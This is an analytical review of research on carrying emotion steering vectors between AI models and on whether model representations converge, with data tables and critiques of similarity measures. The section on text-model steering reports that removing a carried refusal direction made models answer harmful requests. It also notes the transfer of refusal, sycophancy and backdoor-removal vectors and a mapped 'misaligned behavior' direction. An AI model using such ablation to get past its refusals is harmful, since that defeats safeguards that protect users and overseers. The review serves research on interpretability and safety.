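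Ministral-3's vectors have almost no effect unless they are rotated. The rotated vectors multiply the probability of the matching word by about 61 (the exponential of 4.11) or 28, compared with about 143 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. Subtracting them lowers the matching word's log probability by 3.73 or 2.85 and raises the others. The ImageNet result is the cleaner test because the neutral faces came from AffectNet, as did the test photographs.

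The result also holds for the other pairs that include Ministral-3:

| From and to | Native | Not rotated | Neutral faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 0.04 | 4.11 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-VL to Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.06 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Ministral-3 to InternVL3.5 | 2.19 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 1.15 |
| InternVL3.5 to Ministral-3 | 1.29 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| InternVL3.5 to Qwen3-VL | 4.96 | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.89 |
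| Qwen3-VL to InternVL3.5 | 2.19 | 2.11 | 1.98 | 1.58 |

In the first four rows, the rotated vectors have 69% to 89% of the native effect when the rotation comes from neutral faces and 52% to 67% when it comes from ImageNet. In the last two rows, the models are related and already share much of their coordinate system, so the vectors work without rotation. Rotating them weakens the steering. This happens with the rotation from neutral faces even though it raises the cosine with the native vectors from .71 to .83.

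Emotion vectors derived from stories also transfer between models. Xing and colleagues took Ministral-3's vectors from the Qwen3-Max stories and moved them into Qwen3-VL with the same two rotations, which they had fitted only on pictures. The matching word's score rose by 2.83 with the rotation fitted on neutral faces and by 3.01 with the one fitted on ImageNet.

### Could any added vector have this effect?

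Adding a vector half as long as the activation is a large disturbance, which may change a model's answer whatever the vector represents. Armstrong and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Syed that had this problem. Syed mapped a direction for misaligned behavior across four model families. The mapped direction changed the target models' behavior, but random directions changed it about as much, so the result was not evidence that the concept had transferred.

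Xing and colleagues answer this objection for emotion words with controls. Steering with random vectors of the same length barely changes how likely the matching word is. Randomly rotating Ministral-3's vectors preserves their lengths and the angles between them, but the rotated vectors also have almost no effect. The steering therefore depends on the vectors' directions in Qwen3-VL, not only on their lengths and relative angles. The original vectors also make the other five emotion words less likely on average, whereas all six words would become more likely if the vectors only made Qwen3-VL's answers more emotional.

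A map fitted by regression could also cause a nonspecific effect by itself. Regression can stretch some directions and shrink others, so it may turn even a random direction into one that strongly affects the target model. Armstrong and colleagues checked for this by sending random source directions through the same map. Xing and colleagues used a rotation, which only turns a random direction into another random direction, so the ordinary random control is enough for their design.

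### Consensus vectors and Gemma-3

Xing and colleagues also steered with the vectors that they had averaged over three models. To build these consensus vectors, they rotated the models' activations $X_m$ on the same pictures into a common space, choosing the rotations $R_m$ so that each model came as close as possible to the average of all three:

$$\min_{R_1,R_2,R_3}\ \sum_{m=1}^{3}\|X_m R_m - G\|_F^2, \qquad G = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} X_m R_m$$

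They then rotated every emotion vector into this space and averaged the 21 vectors for each emotion, one from each of three models for each of seven sources of stories or images. In Qwen3-VL, the resulting consensus vectors raised the matching word by 5.60, more than the model's own AffectNet vectors did. But a third of the averaged vectors came from Qwen3-VL itself, and another third came from its relative InternVL3.5.

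Gemma-3 12B and 27B provide a better test because neither contributed to the consensus. Their activations have 3,840 and 5,376 coordinates, while those of the other three models have 4,096. Xing and colleagues therefore fitted a map from the common space to each Gemma model, again using only neutral faces or ImageNet photographs. They steered at a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.5. The table gives the cosine with Gemma's own vectors and the change in the log-probability of the matching word.

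| Vector added to Gemma-3 | 12B, cosine | 12B, change | 27B, cosine | 27B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3's own | 1 | +3.66 | 1 | +4.04 |
| Consensus, neutral faces | .63 | +3.59 | .59 | +3.47 |
| Qwen3-VL, neutral faces | .75 | +2.90 | .73 | +3.01 |
| Ministral-3, neutral faces | .75 | +2.66 | .72 | +2.39 |
| InternVL3.5, neutral faces | .70 | +2.69 | .66 | +2.57 |
| Consensus, ImageNet | .42 | +3.35 | .39 | +3.16 |
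| Qwen3-VL, ImageNet | .46 | +2.15 | .42 | +2.14 |
| Ministral-3, ImageNet | .50 | +2.15 | .43 | +1.67 |
| InternVL3.5, ImageNet | .37 | +1.67 | .34 | +1.72 |
| Random | – | −0.03 | – | +0.39 |

The consensus vectors have 92% to 98% of the effect of Gemma-3's own vectors in the 12B model and 78% to 86% in the 27B model. They steer both models better than vectors from any other single model do. They don't make the other five words less likely on average, but at this strength Gemma-3's own vectors barely do either.

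With neutral faces, the consensus vectors steer better than the single-model vectors, even though their cosine with Gemma's own vectors is lower. This can happen if part of Gemma's own vector has no effect on the answer. Suppose that vector is (.8, .6), where only the first coordinate affects the answer and the second reflects some other feature of the AffectNet photographs. A single-model vector might have .62 and .42 on these coordinates, and a consensus vector .78 and 0, with the rest of each vector's length in unrelated directions. Their cosines with Gemma's own vector are then .75 and .62, but their effects on the answer are proportional to .62 and .78, compared with .8 for Gemma's own vector.

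Results from Qwen3-VL support this explanation. Xing and colleagues split each of the model's AffectNet vectors into a part inside the space spanned by the differences between the consensus vectors and a part outside it. The inside part accounts for only about 60% of the squared length, but by itself it raised the matching word by 5.14, slightly more than the whole vector did. The outside part raised it by 0.68.

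It isn't clear that the consensus vectors are better because they combine models. They also average seven sources, while the single-model vectors apparently come from AffectNet alone. Averaging seven sources within one model would also cancel features specific to one collection of photographs, and might give the same improvement. Xing and colleagues could test this by transferring a seven-source average from Qwen3-VL alone.

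### Valence, words or emotions?

Most of these results are averages over six emotions, and a transfer of valence alone could produce the same averages. Suppose that each rotated vector carries only pleasantness or unpleasantness, and count "happy" and "surprised" as pleasant. The anger vector would then raise "afraid", "sad" and "disgusted" as much as "angry". If every word with the same valence as the added vector rose by 4.11 and every word with the opposite valence fell by 5.04, the average over the other five words would be

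$$\frac{1}{6}\left[4\cdot\frac{3(4.11)-2(5.04)}{5}+2\cdot\frac{4.11-4(5.04)}{5}\right]\approx -0.77$$

Xing and colleagues found this value with neutral faces. To rule out this explanation, they would need to report the change in each word for each rotated vector.

Other evidence suggests that more than valence transfers. The first principal component accounts for 34% of the variance in Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors, so vectors that varied along only one axis could have an average cosine of at most about .58 (the square root of .34) with them. The vectors transferred with the rotation from neutral faces average .70. Xing and colleagues also show two photographs for which Qwen3-VL, steered with the consensus vectors, gave different answers for anger, disgust, fear and sadness, with matching facial details. But they selected these examples, and the consensus vectors were partly based on Qwen3-VL.

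The test also can't easily distinguish an emotion vector from one that only makes the word "afraid" more likely. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that such word-promoting vectors also transfer between models. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation on some words and used it to map the vectors for other words from one model to another. When they transferred the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, into the image positions of a small Qwen3-VL model, the Qwen model described a photographed dog as an elephant.

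Xing and colleagues looked beyond emotion words only when they steered a model with its own vectors. Qwen3-VL's vectors changed its answer about a person's emotion on 47% of photographs, but its answer about the person's gender on only 2%. Adding the anger or fear vector also made the model more likely to call the scene dangerous, and adding the happiness vector made it more likely to call the scene safe.

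Log-probabilities can also make the effect look larger than it is. If Qwen3-VL gives "afraid" a probability of .0001 for a smiling face, multiplying it by 61 gives only .006, and the answer remains "happy". Even with Qwen3-VL's own vectors, steering toward disgust changed the answer to "disgusted" on 32 of 3,500 photographs (0.9%). Success rates for the other five emotions ranged from 14% to 60%.

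The evidence therefore covers six emotions in models that read images, and most of it is based on one word of each answer. A more demanding test would be to repeat Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment, in which emotion vectors changed which activities Claude preferred, but with a vector from Llama steering Gemma. This would show whether a transferred vector affects a model's choices as well as its descriptions.

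### Steering text models with other concepts

Studies of concepts other than emotion show that transferred vectors can change whole responses. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang et al., 2025) used linear maps to align concept vectors from different language models, then used the mapped vectors to control the target models' behavior. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani et al., 2025) used learned maps to transfer vectors for refusing harmful requests and for removing backdoors, hidden behaviors set off by a particular trigger.

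Transfer can fail even within one family. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular European language and mapped them into Gemma 2 9B. The mapped vectors worked about as well as native ones for some languages and had almost no effect for others, with few in between. Averaging over languages would hide this split, and averaging over emotions could hide a similar one.

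Researchers can also fit a map without running any text through the models. A model scores each possible next token using that token's unembedding vector. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between the unembedding vectors of 100,000 tokens in two models. They used it to transfer steering vectors for behaviors such as sycophancy and refusal from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. This works most easily within a family, because the models divide text into the same tokens. Murphy and Brostow compared five families by using only words that are single tokens in all of them.

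Their results also help to judge Xing and colleagues' use of rotations. Between language models from different families, a rotation fitted on 6,000 words and tested on 300 others achieved 92% of the steering effect of the best linear map. At least for these word vectors, restricting the map to a rotation, which cannot stretch them, reduces the steering effect only slightly.

The most thorough test of specificity concerns refusal. Armstrong and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones. Adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests. They carried it between models in 100 ordered pairs and measured the effect as a share of what the target's own direction achieved:

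| Direction added to the target | Share of native effect |
|---|---|
| Carried, map fitted on mathematics problems | 2% |
| Carried, map fitted on general questions | 54% |
| Carried, general questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% |
| Random source direction, carried through the general map | 0% |
| Random direction in the target | 1% |

The two random controls show that the effect is specific to the refusal direction. With the added prompts, directions transferred equally well within and between families. The reverse experiment also worked. Removing the transferred direction made models answer harmful requests, and the general map produced 71% of the native effect.

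The 102% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the 32 extra prompts used to fit the map contain the contrast that defines the refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues point out that one could also rebuild the direction in the target model from such prompts. The 54% result for general questions is more comparable to Xing and colleagues' ImageNet test, which also used no examples chosen for the concept. The better results with neutral faces also fit the coverage explanation, since faces are closer than ordinary photographs to what the emotion vectors distinguish.

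### Model size and steering strength

According to Armstrong and colleagues, a 2026 study by Agarwal found that steering between models with different architectures works for most concepts in models above about 1.7 billion parameters and gets worse below that size. But in Armstrong and colleagues' own refusal experiments, the two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, reached 97% and 102% of the native effect once the map included harmful and harmless prompts.

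A comparison at one steering strength, such as the win rate Agarwal used, can also mislead. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, models that use tools over several steps. In all five cases Pinto could score, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it ranged from .07 to 1.11. The same could happen when comparing a carried vector with a native one, because a weaker vector can match a stronger one once the stronger one has reached its maximum effect.

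Xing and colleagues' percentages may slightly overstate the potency of the carried vectors. Qwen3-VL's own vectors raised the matching word by 1.66 at a strength of .1 and by 4.96 at .5, so five times the strength gave only three times the effect. If the curve flattens steadily, its own vectors need a strength of at most about .40 to match the carried vectors' 4.11 with neutral faces, and at most about .30 to match their 3.33 with ImageNet. Measured by the strength needed, the carried vectors are then at most about 80% and 60% as potent as Qwen3-VL's own, compared with 83% and 67% when measured by effect.

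Judging by the same curve, the cosines can explain the effect of the ImageNet vectors but probably not all of the effect of the story vectors. If only the part of a carried vector along the native one mattered, the ImageNet vectors, with a cosine of .47, would act like native vectors at a strength of about .24. Native vectors at that strength should have an effect between 2.8 and 3.9, and the observed effect was 3.33. The story vectors, with a cosine of .29, would act like native vectors at about .15 and raise the matching word by 2.0 to 2.4, assuming that native story vectors follow a similar curve. They raised it by 3.01, so they probably work partly through directions that Qwen3-VL's own story vectors don't contain.

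## Do shared emotion spaces support the hypothesis that representations converge?

Emotion vectors from Ministral-3, once mapped into Qwen3-VL's coordinates, can steer Qwen3-VL with most of the effect of its own vectors. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) offer a general theory of why separately trained networks should match in this way in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces", even when they differ in task, training data and modality (such as text or images). The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, the training data are the shadows, and capable models recover the things that cast them.

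### What the hypothesis claims

Under the hypothesis, different models have similar representations, and the similarity grows as models become more capable. The similarity also doesn't depend on shared data or a shared modality, and it reflects the world, not just a habit of the companies that build the models. Evidence for one of these claims can leave the others unresolved.

By a statistical model of reality, Huh and colleagues mean a representation of which events tend to occur together. They work this out for an idealized world in which every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Suppose a network learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the inner product of its vectors for observations $a$ and $b$ approaches

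$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If a scream and a running person each occur in 1% of moments, and occur together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. If they were unrelated, the logarithm would be 0. Each picture and each sentence corresponds to one event, so these probabilities are the same for pictures as for sentences. A network that learns from either will end up with the same inner products.

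The derivation shows how representations could converge, but not that they do, because real sentences leave out information and language models learn by predicting the next token. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover observations that lose information. In one of their tests, the representations of language models matched those of image models better when captions were more detailed, as we would expect if missing information limits the match.

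Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. First, the more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations can serve them all. A model that only sorts reviews into positive and negative can ignore the difference between fear and anger, but a model that predicts what a character does next can't, because frightened characters tend to flee and angry ones to attack. Second, larger networks can express more functions, which makes them more likely to find the best one. Third, networks tend toward the simplest solution that fits their data, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

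### The original evidence

To measure the trend, Huh and colleagues used neighbor overlap. For each of $n$ inputs, they found the $k$ nearest other inputs in each model and counted how many appeared in both lists:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 image models, those that solved more of 19 visual tasks had more similar representations. They then compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the captions to the language models and the pictures to the image models. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbors in common with the image models.

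The highest overlap in that comparison was .16, or 1.6 of 10 neighbors. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$, which is about .01, so .16 is well above chance but far below a full match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. Their main experiments don't compare language models with one another, so they are only indirect evidence about whether Llama and Mistral become more alike.

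"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses neighbor overlap after trying CKA, which takes all pairs of inputs into account and showed only a very weak trend. It argues that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Most studies of emotion geometry do include such pairs, for example "grateful" and "hostile".

### How calibration works

Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can appear to converge when they haven't, because CKA is inflated in wider models and searching for the best-matching layers raises scores more in deeper models, which have more pairs of layers. For 1,024 random vectors, the approximation that Murphy and colleagues quote gives a CKA of about .16 when both models have 192 coordinates and .89 when both have 8,192. The models in this experiment span roughly that range of widths. The inflation is smaller for real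 activations, but it still grows with width.

Their calibration removes both effects by applying the whole procedure to shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order in all its layers, and search for the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Put the real score and the shuffled scores in one list and find the threshold $\tau$ that separates off the top 5%. With 200 shuffles, $\tau$ is the 191st of the 201 values in ascending order.
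4. Rescale the real score $s$ so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

Suppose two small models have a CKA of .50 and a threshold of .30, and two large ones have a CKA of .60 and a threshold of .50. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls from .29 to .20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. Before calibration, linear CKA correlated at .86 with the language model's capability, though a trend this consistent across models can still be as slight as the one Huh and colleagues found. Calibration reduced the correlation to .45, and for a measure derived from Procrustes alignment it fell from .89 to .39. For neighbor overlap it stayed near .85.

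From this they propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Two models can have the same neighbors for every input even if their distances differ, though having all the same distances would guarantee the same neighbors.

### The reply and the dispute over distances

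Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. The threshold comes from the highest shuffled score in any pair of layers, which may involve a different layer from the highest real score. For example, suppose a model's middle layer has a real score of .50 and a threshold of .10, and a later layer has a real score of .45 and a threshold of .40. Calibrating the highest score across layers gives about .17, because it compares the middle layer's score with the later layer's threshold. Calibrating the middle layer by itself gives .44.

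The chance level of CKA rises with the number of directions that effectively share the variance, so a single layer with many such directions can lower a large model's calibrated score. In the first generation of LLaMA models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from .68 to −.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from each model's activations, without comparing models. When they calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend with language-model size kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question. The fixed-layer trend may still be weak, so it does not settle the question in favor of the Platonic hypothesis.

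A month earlier, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had challenged the restriction to local neighborhoods on different grounds. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, the paper compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links. Two models can share links even if their distances differ. After calibration, both neighbor overlap and link overlap generally rose with model capacity.

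You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau'}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the normalized distances in the two models. As they made $\tau'$ smaller, the scores fell and the trend flattened. But their middle setting, $\tau' = .01$, is already very strict. Distances that differ by 1% get a weight of .37, and distances that differ by 10% get almost none. Failing such a test doesn't rule out that the models' distances are roughly the same.

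The evidence from spanning trees is also only partly independent, because the tree comparison mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor comparison. Every tree links each input to its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links that two models share. The number of remaining shared links exceeds chance, but no trend with model size has been established.

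*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) explains how representations in different models could have the same neighbors at different distances. It treats each representation as a weighted sum of a few attributes plus noise. An object's attributes are the same for every model, but the weights depend on the model's design and training. Guilt and shame, for example, are both unpleasant and both concern the self, so they would be neighbors in any model that represents these attributes. The distance between them would depend on how much weight the model gives to whatever distinguishes them.

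In this account, stronger models are more alike because more data means less noise. In support, Bangachev and colleagues show that language models and text-embedding models match better on single words that are more frequent. If emotion vectors behave the same way, families should agree more about "happy" and "sad" than about the rarer "exasperated" and "brooding". Jeong's similarity tables could test this, though the passages convey each emotion through many words besides its name.

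### Untrained networks can also be similar

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report a result that seems to contradict the hypothesis that representations converge. They compared 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The average CKA was .864 for versions with random weights and .612 for the trained models. Neighbor overlap was also higher with random weights, at .592 against .435. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design and that training makes models less similar.

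The random networks are probably similar because they process the same problems. A random network has not learned to attend to particular words, so it works much like an average of random word vectors, and problems from the same test share wording and format. The inflation of CKA with width can't fully explain the similarity, because the overlap of .592 with five neighbors is almost a hundred times the chance level.

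It is less clear that training reduces similarity. Tang and colleagues found the opposite with debiased CKA, which rose from .46 in untrained models to .69 in trained ones. Usama and Chang's averages for trained models also vary, from .83 for easy problems to .90 for hard ones. The figure for random networks lies between these two, so the result depends on which layers and problems are averaged. Even if training reduces similarity at first, the Platonic hypothesis could still hold, because it concerns differences between weaker and stronger trained models. Training could make networks less similar early on and make the more capable ones more similar later.

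Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If models converge by representing the world correctly, they should be most alike on problems they can solve. But they were more alike on hard problems, with an average CKA of .897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and .830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was an exception, with .76 for hard problems and .89 for easy ones.

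None of the emotion studies includes untrained networks, so we can't tell how much of the similarity between two families' emotion tables is due to learning.

### Do emotion spaces become more similar as models grow?

Emotion tables from different families are clearly similar. No published emotion study appears to apply the calibration of Gröger and colleagues, but it would probably change little in Jeong's comparison of twelve small models. Shuffled tables have an average correlation of 0 regardless of model width, and Jeong chose each model's layer without looking at the other models. If the calibration threshold were .25, for example, the average correlation between families would fall from .825 to .77. Calibration would matter more for studies that report CKA or the best result from many layers.

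The hypothesis also requires representations to become more alike as models get larger, but there is almost no evidence of this for emotion. In Jeong's comparison, pairs of families that include a 7B or 8B model are no more alike on average than pairs of smaller models.

Individual pairs don't suggest a trend either. Qwen 2.5 1.5B matches Llama 3.1 8B less well (.742) than it matches Llama 3.2 3B (.813). If each model had a noisy copy of one ideal table, with less noise in larger models, it would match the 8B model better. This is only one case among few models, and size is only a rough substitute for capability, which none of the emotion studies uses as a predictor.

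Jeong does report that two other quantities, anisotropy and the spread of the cosines, fall as models get larger, with rank correlations of −.82 and −.89 across the twelve models. Jeong describes this as emotion geometry maturing. But each quantity is measured within a single model, so neither can show that models become more alike. The twelve models are also six pairs of base and tuned versions, so there are only about six independent cases, with Gemma-3 1B at the extreme. A falling spread means that cosines vary less across pairs of emotions in larger models, whereas Jeong writes that larger models differentiate emotions more.

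In other studies, scores may already be too high to reveal a trend. In the held-out test by Xing and colleagues, the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma-3 had the same median score, but that score was probably close to the highest possible with six emotions. Hollowell's Gemma 2 models already agree at above .99, so larger models could hardly agree more. These models also all belong to one family.

The Aristotelian version is also untested for emotions, since no comparison between families reports neighbor overlap. Such a test would need a long list of emotions. With six emotions and two neighbors, unrelated models would have an average overlap of .40 by chance, compared with .06 for 171 emotions and ten neighbors. Shi and colleagues show that a fixed number of neighbors covers shorter distances when there are more inputs, so the length of the list also changes what the test measures. The three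 nearest neighbors of "afraid" might include "desperate" in a list of 21 emotions, but only near-synonyms in a list of 171.

### Emotions in text, in images and in reality

Xing and colleagues provide the only evidence on emotions across modalities. Within each of their three models, an emotion's text vector and image vector have a cosine similarity of only .15 to .31, but the two sets of vectors correspond to each other and have similar effects in steering. This fits the idea that both modalities reflect one arrangement. But the models were trained on text and images together, so they had many opportunities to learn which descriptions go with which faces. A test closer to the original experiments would compare a text-only model processing stories with an image-only model processing photographs of faces.

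Their finding that the source of the stimuli changes the geometry more than the model does fits poorly with the hypothesis, which predicts that different views of the same emotions lead to the same arrangement. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, though, because Huh and colleagues expect a weaker match when observations leave information out. For example, photographs of fear and surprise can look alike even when the situations behind them differ.

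It is unclear what "reality" would mean for emotions. Colors have an independent standard. Huh and colleagues show that color similarities learned from text and from the pixels of photographs both roughly match a color space designed to reflect human perception. Emotion studies use ratings of valence and arousal, but these come from people judging words, so they aren't independent of language, and they describe only part of the geometry.

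Landau and Keren (2026) raise a more general objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. Similarity measures show that two systems organize information alike, but not what their internal states are about. Landau and Keren draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If dogs and badly lit horses both cause the same state, correlation alone doesn't determine whether that state represents dogs. Similarly, an "afraid" vector might represent fear, descriptions of fear or the vocabulary of suspense. Landau and Keren think the answer has to come from how the rest of the system uses the state, which makes steering more relevant than a similarity table.

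Huh and colleagues also note a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the statistics behind their observations, without settling the nature of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation, arguing that the model of reality it refers to isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Huh and colleagues could answer that models converge on a representation *of* those statistics, which is how they phrase the claim elsewhere. Emotion research can support at most the modest reading, because it has no measure of emotional reality independent of how people describe and label emotions.

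### Three explanations for the shared arrangement

Jeong lists three possible reasons why different model families arrange emotions alike and says the data can't distinguish between them. The training objective may lead to this arrangement whenever a model learns from text with emotional content. The families' training texts may overlap so much that the models inherit the same arrangement. Or the arrangement may come from human language itself, for example from how English speakers write about feelings.

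According to Jeong, models with other corpora, other languages or synthetic data could distinguish these explanations. Jeong doesn't spell out the results to expect, but for each explanation taken alone, they would be roughly as follows:

| Comparison | Training objective | Shared data | Structure of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different texts in one language | similar | less similar | similar |
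| Different languages | similar | less similar | less similar, especially for distant languages |
| Same texts, different objective | less similar | similar | similar |

Synthetic data complicates the first comparison. If a developer trains a model on text that another model wrote, the new model can inherit the other's arrangement of emotions without training on any of the same human writing. Two training sets can therefore share no documents and still not be independent.

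Barenholtz has already provided some evidence on the last comparison by classifying emotional stories well above chance using word vectors from methods much simpler than a language model. This suggests that the statistics of language contain part of the emotion structure, whatever the training method. The Platonic hypothesis goes beyond all three explanations because it attributes those statistics to the world people write about. It predicts similarity in every row, provided the models are capable and their texts describe the same world.

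### Models trained on different languages

The closest test with separate training text comes from *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), which compared models that were each trained on a single language. Most belong to the Goldfish family, whose largest versions have 125 million parameters and were trained on 1,000 megabytes of text. Zhou and colleagues found at most 0.1% English in the training texts for the other languages in their main analysis. They gave each model the same sentences in its own language and computed CKA between models, then repeated the comparison with one model's sentences shuffled.

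For 36 pairs of languages, the average CKA at the last layer was .78 with matching sentences and .17 with shuffled ones. Five models of about 1 billion parameters, built by different research groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged .71 with matching sentences and .18 with shuffled ones. So the result doesn't depend on the design that the Goldfish models share, although all the models are transformers that learned to predict text.

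Related languages matched better, at .82 for English and German compared with .64 for Chinese and Arabic. The syntactic difference between two languages was the best single predictor of similarity, with a rank correlation of −.64. Similarity was also higher when the models predicted text better, and it rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. The models also got larger between 10 and 100 megabytes, but at the other steps only the amount of data changed.

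Zhou and colleagues also fitted rotations on translated sentences. For 89% of new sentences, the rotated vector was closest to the vector of the correct translation. They then used the rotations to insert activations from the English model into models of five other languages while those models completed sentences such as "The capital of France is". Inserting an activation that represented a different country made that country's capital more likely in 66% to 85% of cases. Activations taken from the model completing the sentence did so in 76% to 98% of cases, and random activations did so in about half.

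These results make it hard to argue that models are similar only because they learned from the same documents. They also show that similarity grows with data and performance, which the emotion studies do not show. The effect of syntax suggests that the structure of a language matters too, but speakers of related languages often live near one another and write about similar things, which could also explain the effect.

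But the study doesn't test emotions. A model can match translated sentences by their topics, names and numbers without arranging guilt, shame and sadness the way another model does. The translations also give the models the same content by design, much as Jeong gave every model the same passages. Separate training texts aren't fully independent either, because people translate news, books and encyclopedia articles into many languages.

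### Convergence or shared data?

Model families differ in tokenizer, design and data mixture, yet their emotion representations are probably similar in more than valence, which supports convergence. Emotions help to predict what people say and do, so representing them should help any network predict human text. Zhou and colleagues show that separate texts can lead to matching representations of general content, and it would be surprising if emotions, which people everywhere write about, were an exception. The absence of a size trend could mean that models of 1.5 billion parameters already represent something as common as emotion about as well as larger ones do. However, that would not explain the remaining differences between families, which would have to come from noise or from features of each family that don't shrink with size.

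Shared training data can also explain most of these findings, without representations converging toward reality. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 study by Li and colleagues as evidence that overlap in data and tasks causes models to be similar. The families in the emotion studies all learned from large collections of text that probably overlap. That overlap doesn't necessarily grow with the number of parameters, so this explanation is consistent with similarity staying flat as models get larger. It also fits the high similarity of the two Llamas, whose developer probably used related data for both. The transfer of emotion vectors between families is consistent with it too, because vectors should also transfer between models that learned the same things from the same texts.

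The two readings are partly compatible. Huh and colleagues also name data as a driver of convergence, since models receive information about the world through text and images. But the readings lead to different predictions when the data no longer overlap. To test this, researchers could extract emotion vectors from the five 1-billion-parameter models that Zhou and colleagues used, with stories that native speakers write separately in each language. If overlapping documents fully explained the similarity, the emotion tables should be only weakly related. Under the Platonic hypothesis, they should be similar, and increasingly so in more capable models.

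A low score would be ambiguous, though, because emotion words don't always have exact translations and emotional life may differ between cultures. Comparing two English models with no training text in common would avoid that problem. It would show how much of the similarity depends on shared documents, but not whether the rest comes from the English language or from the world it describes.
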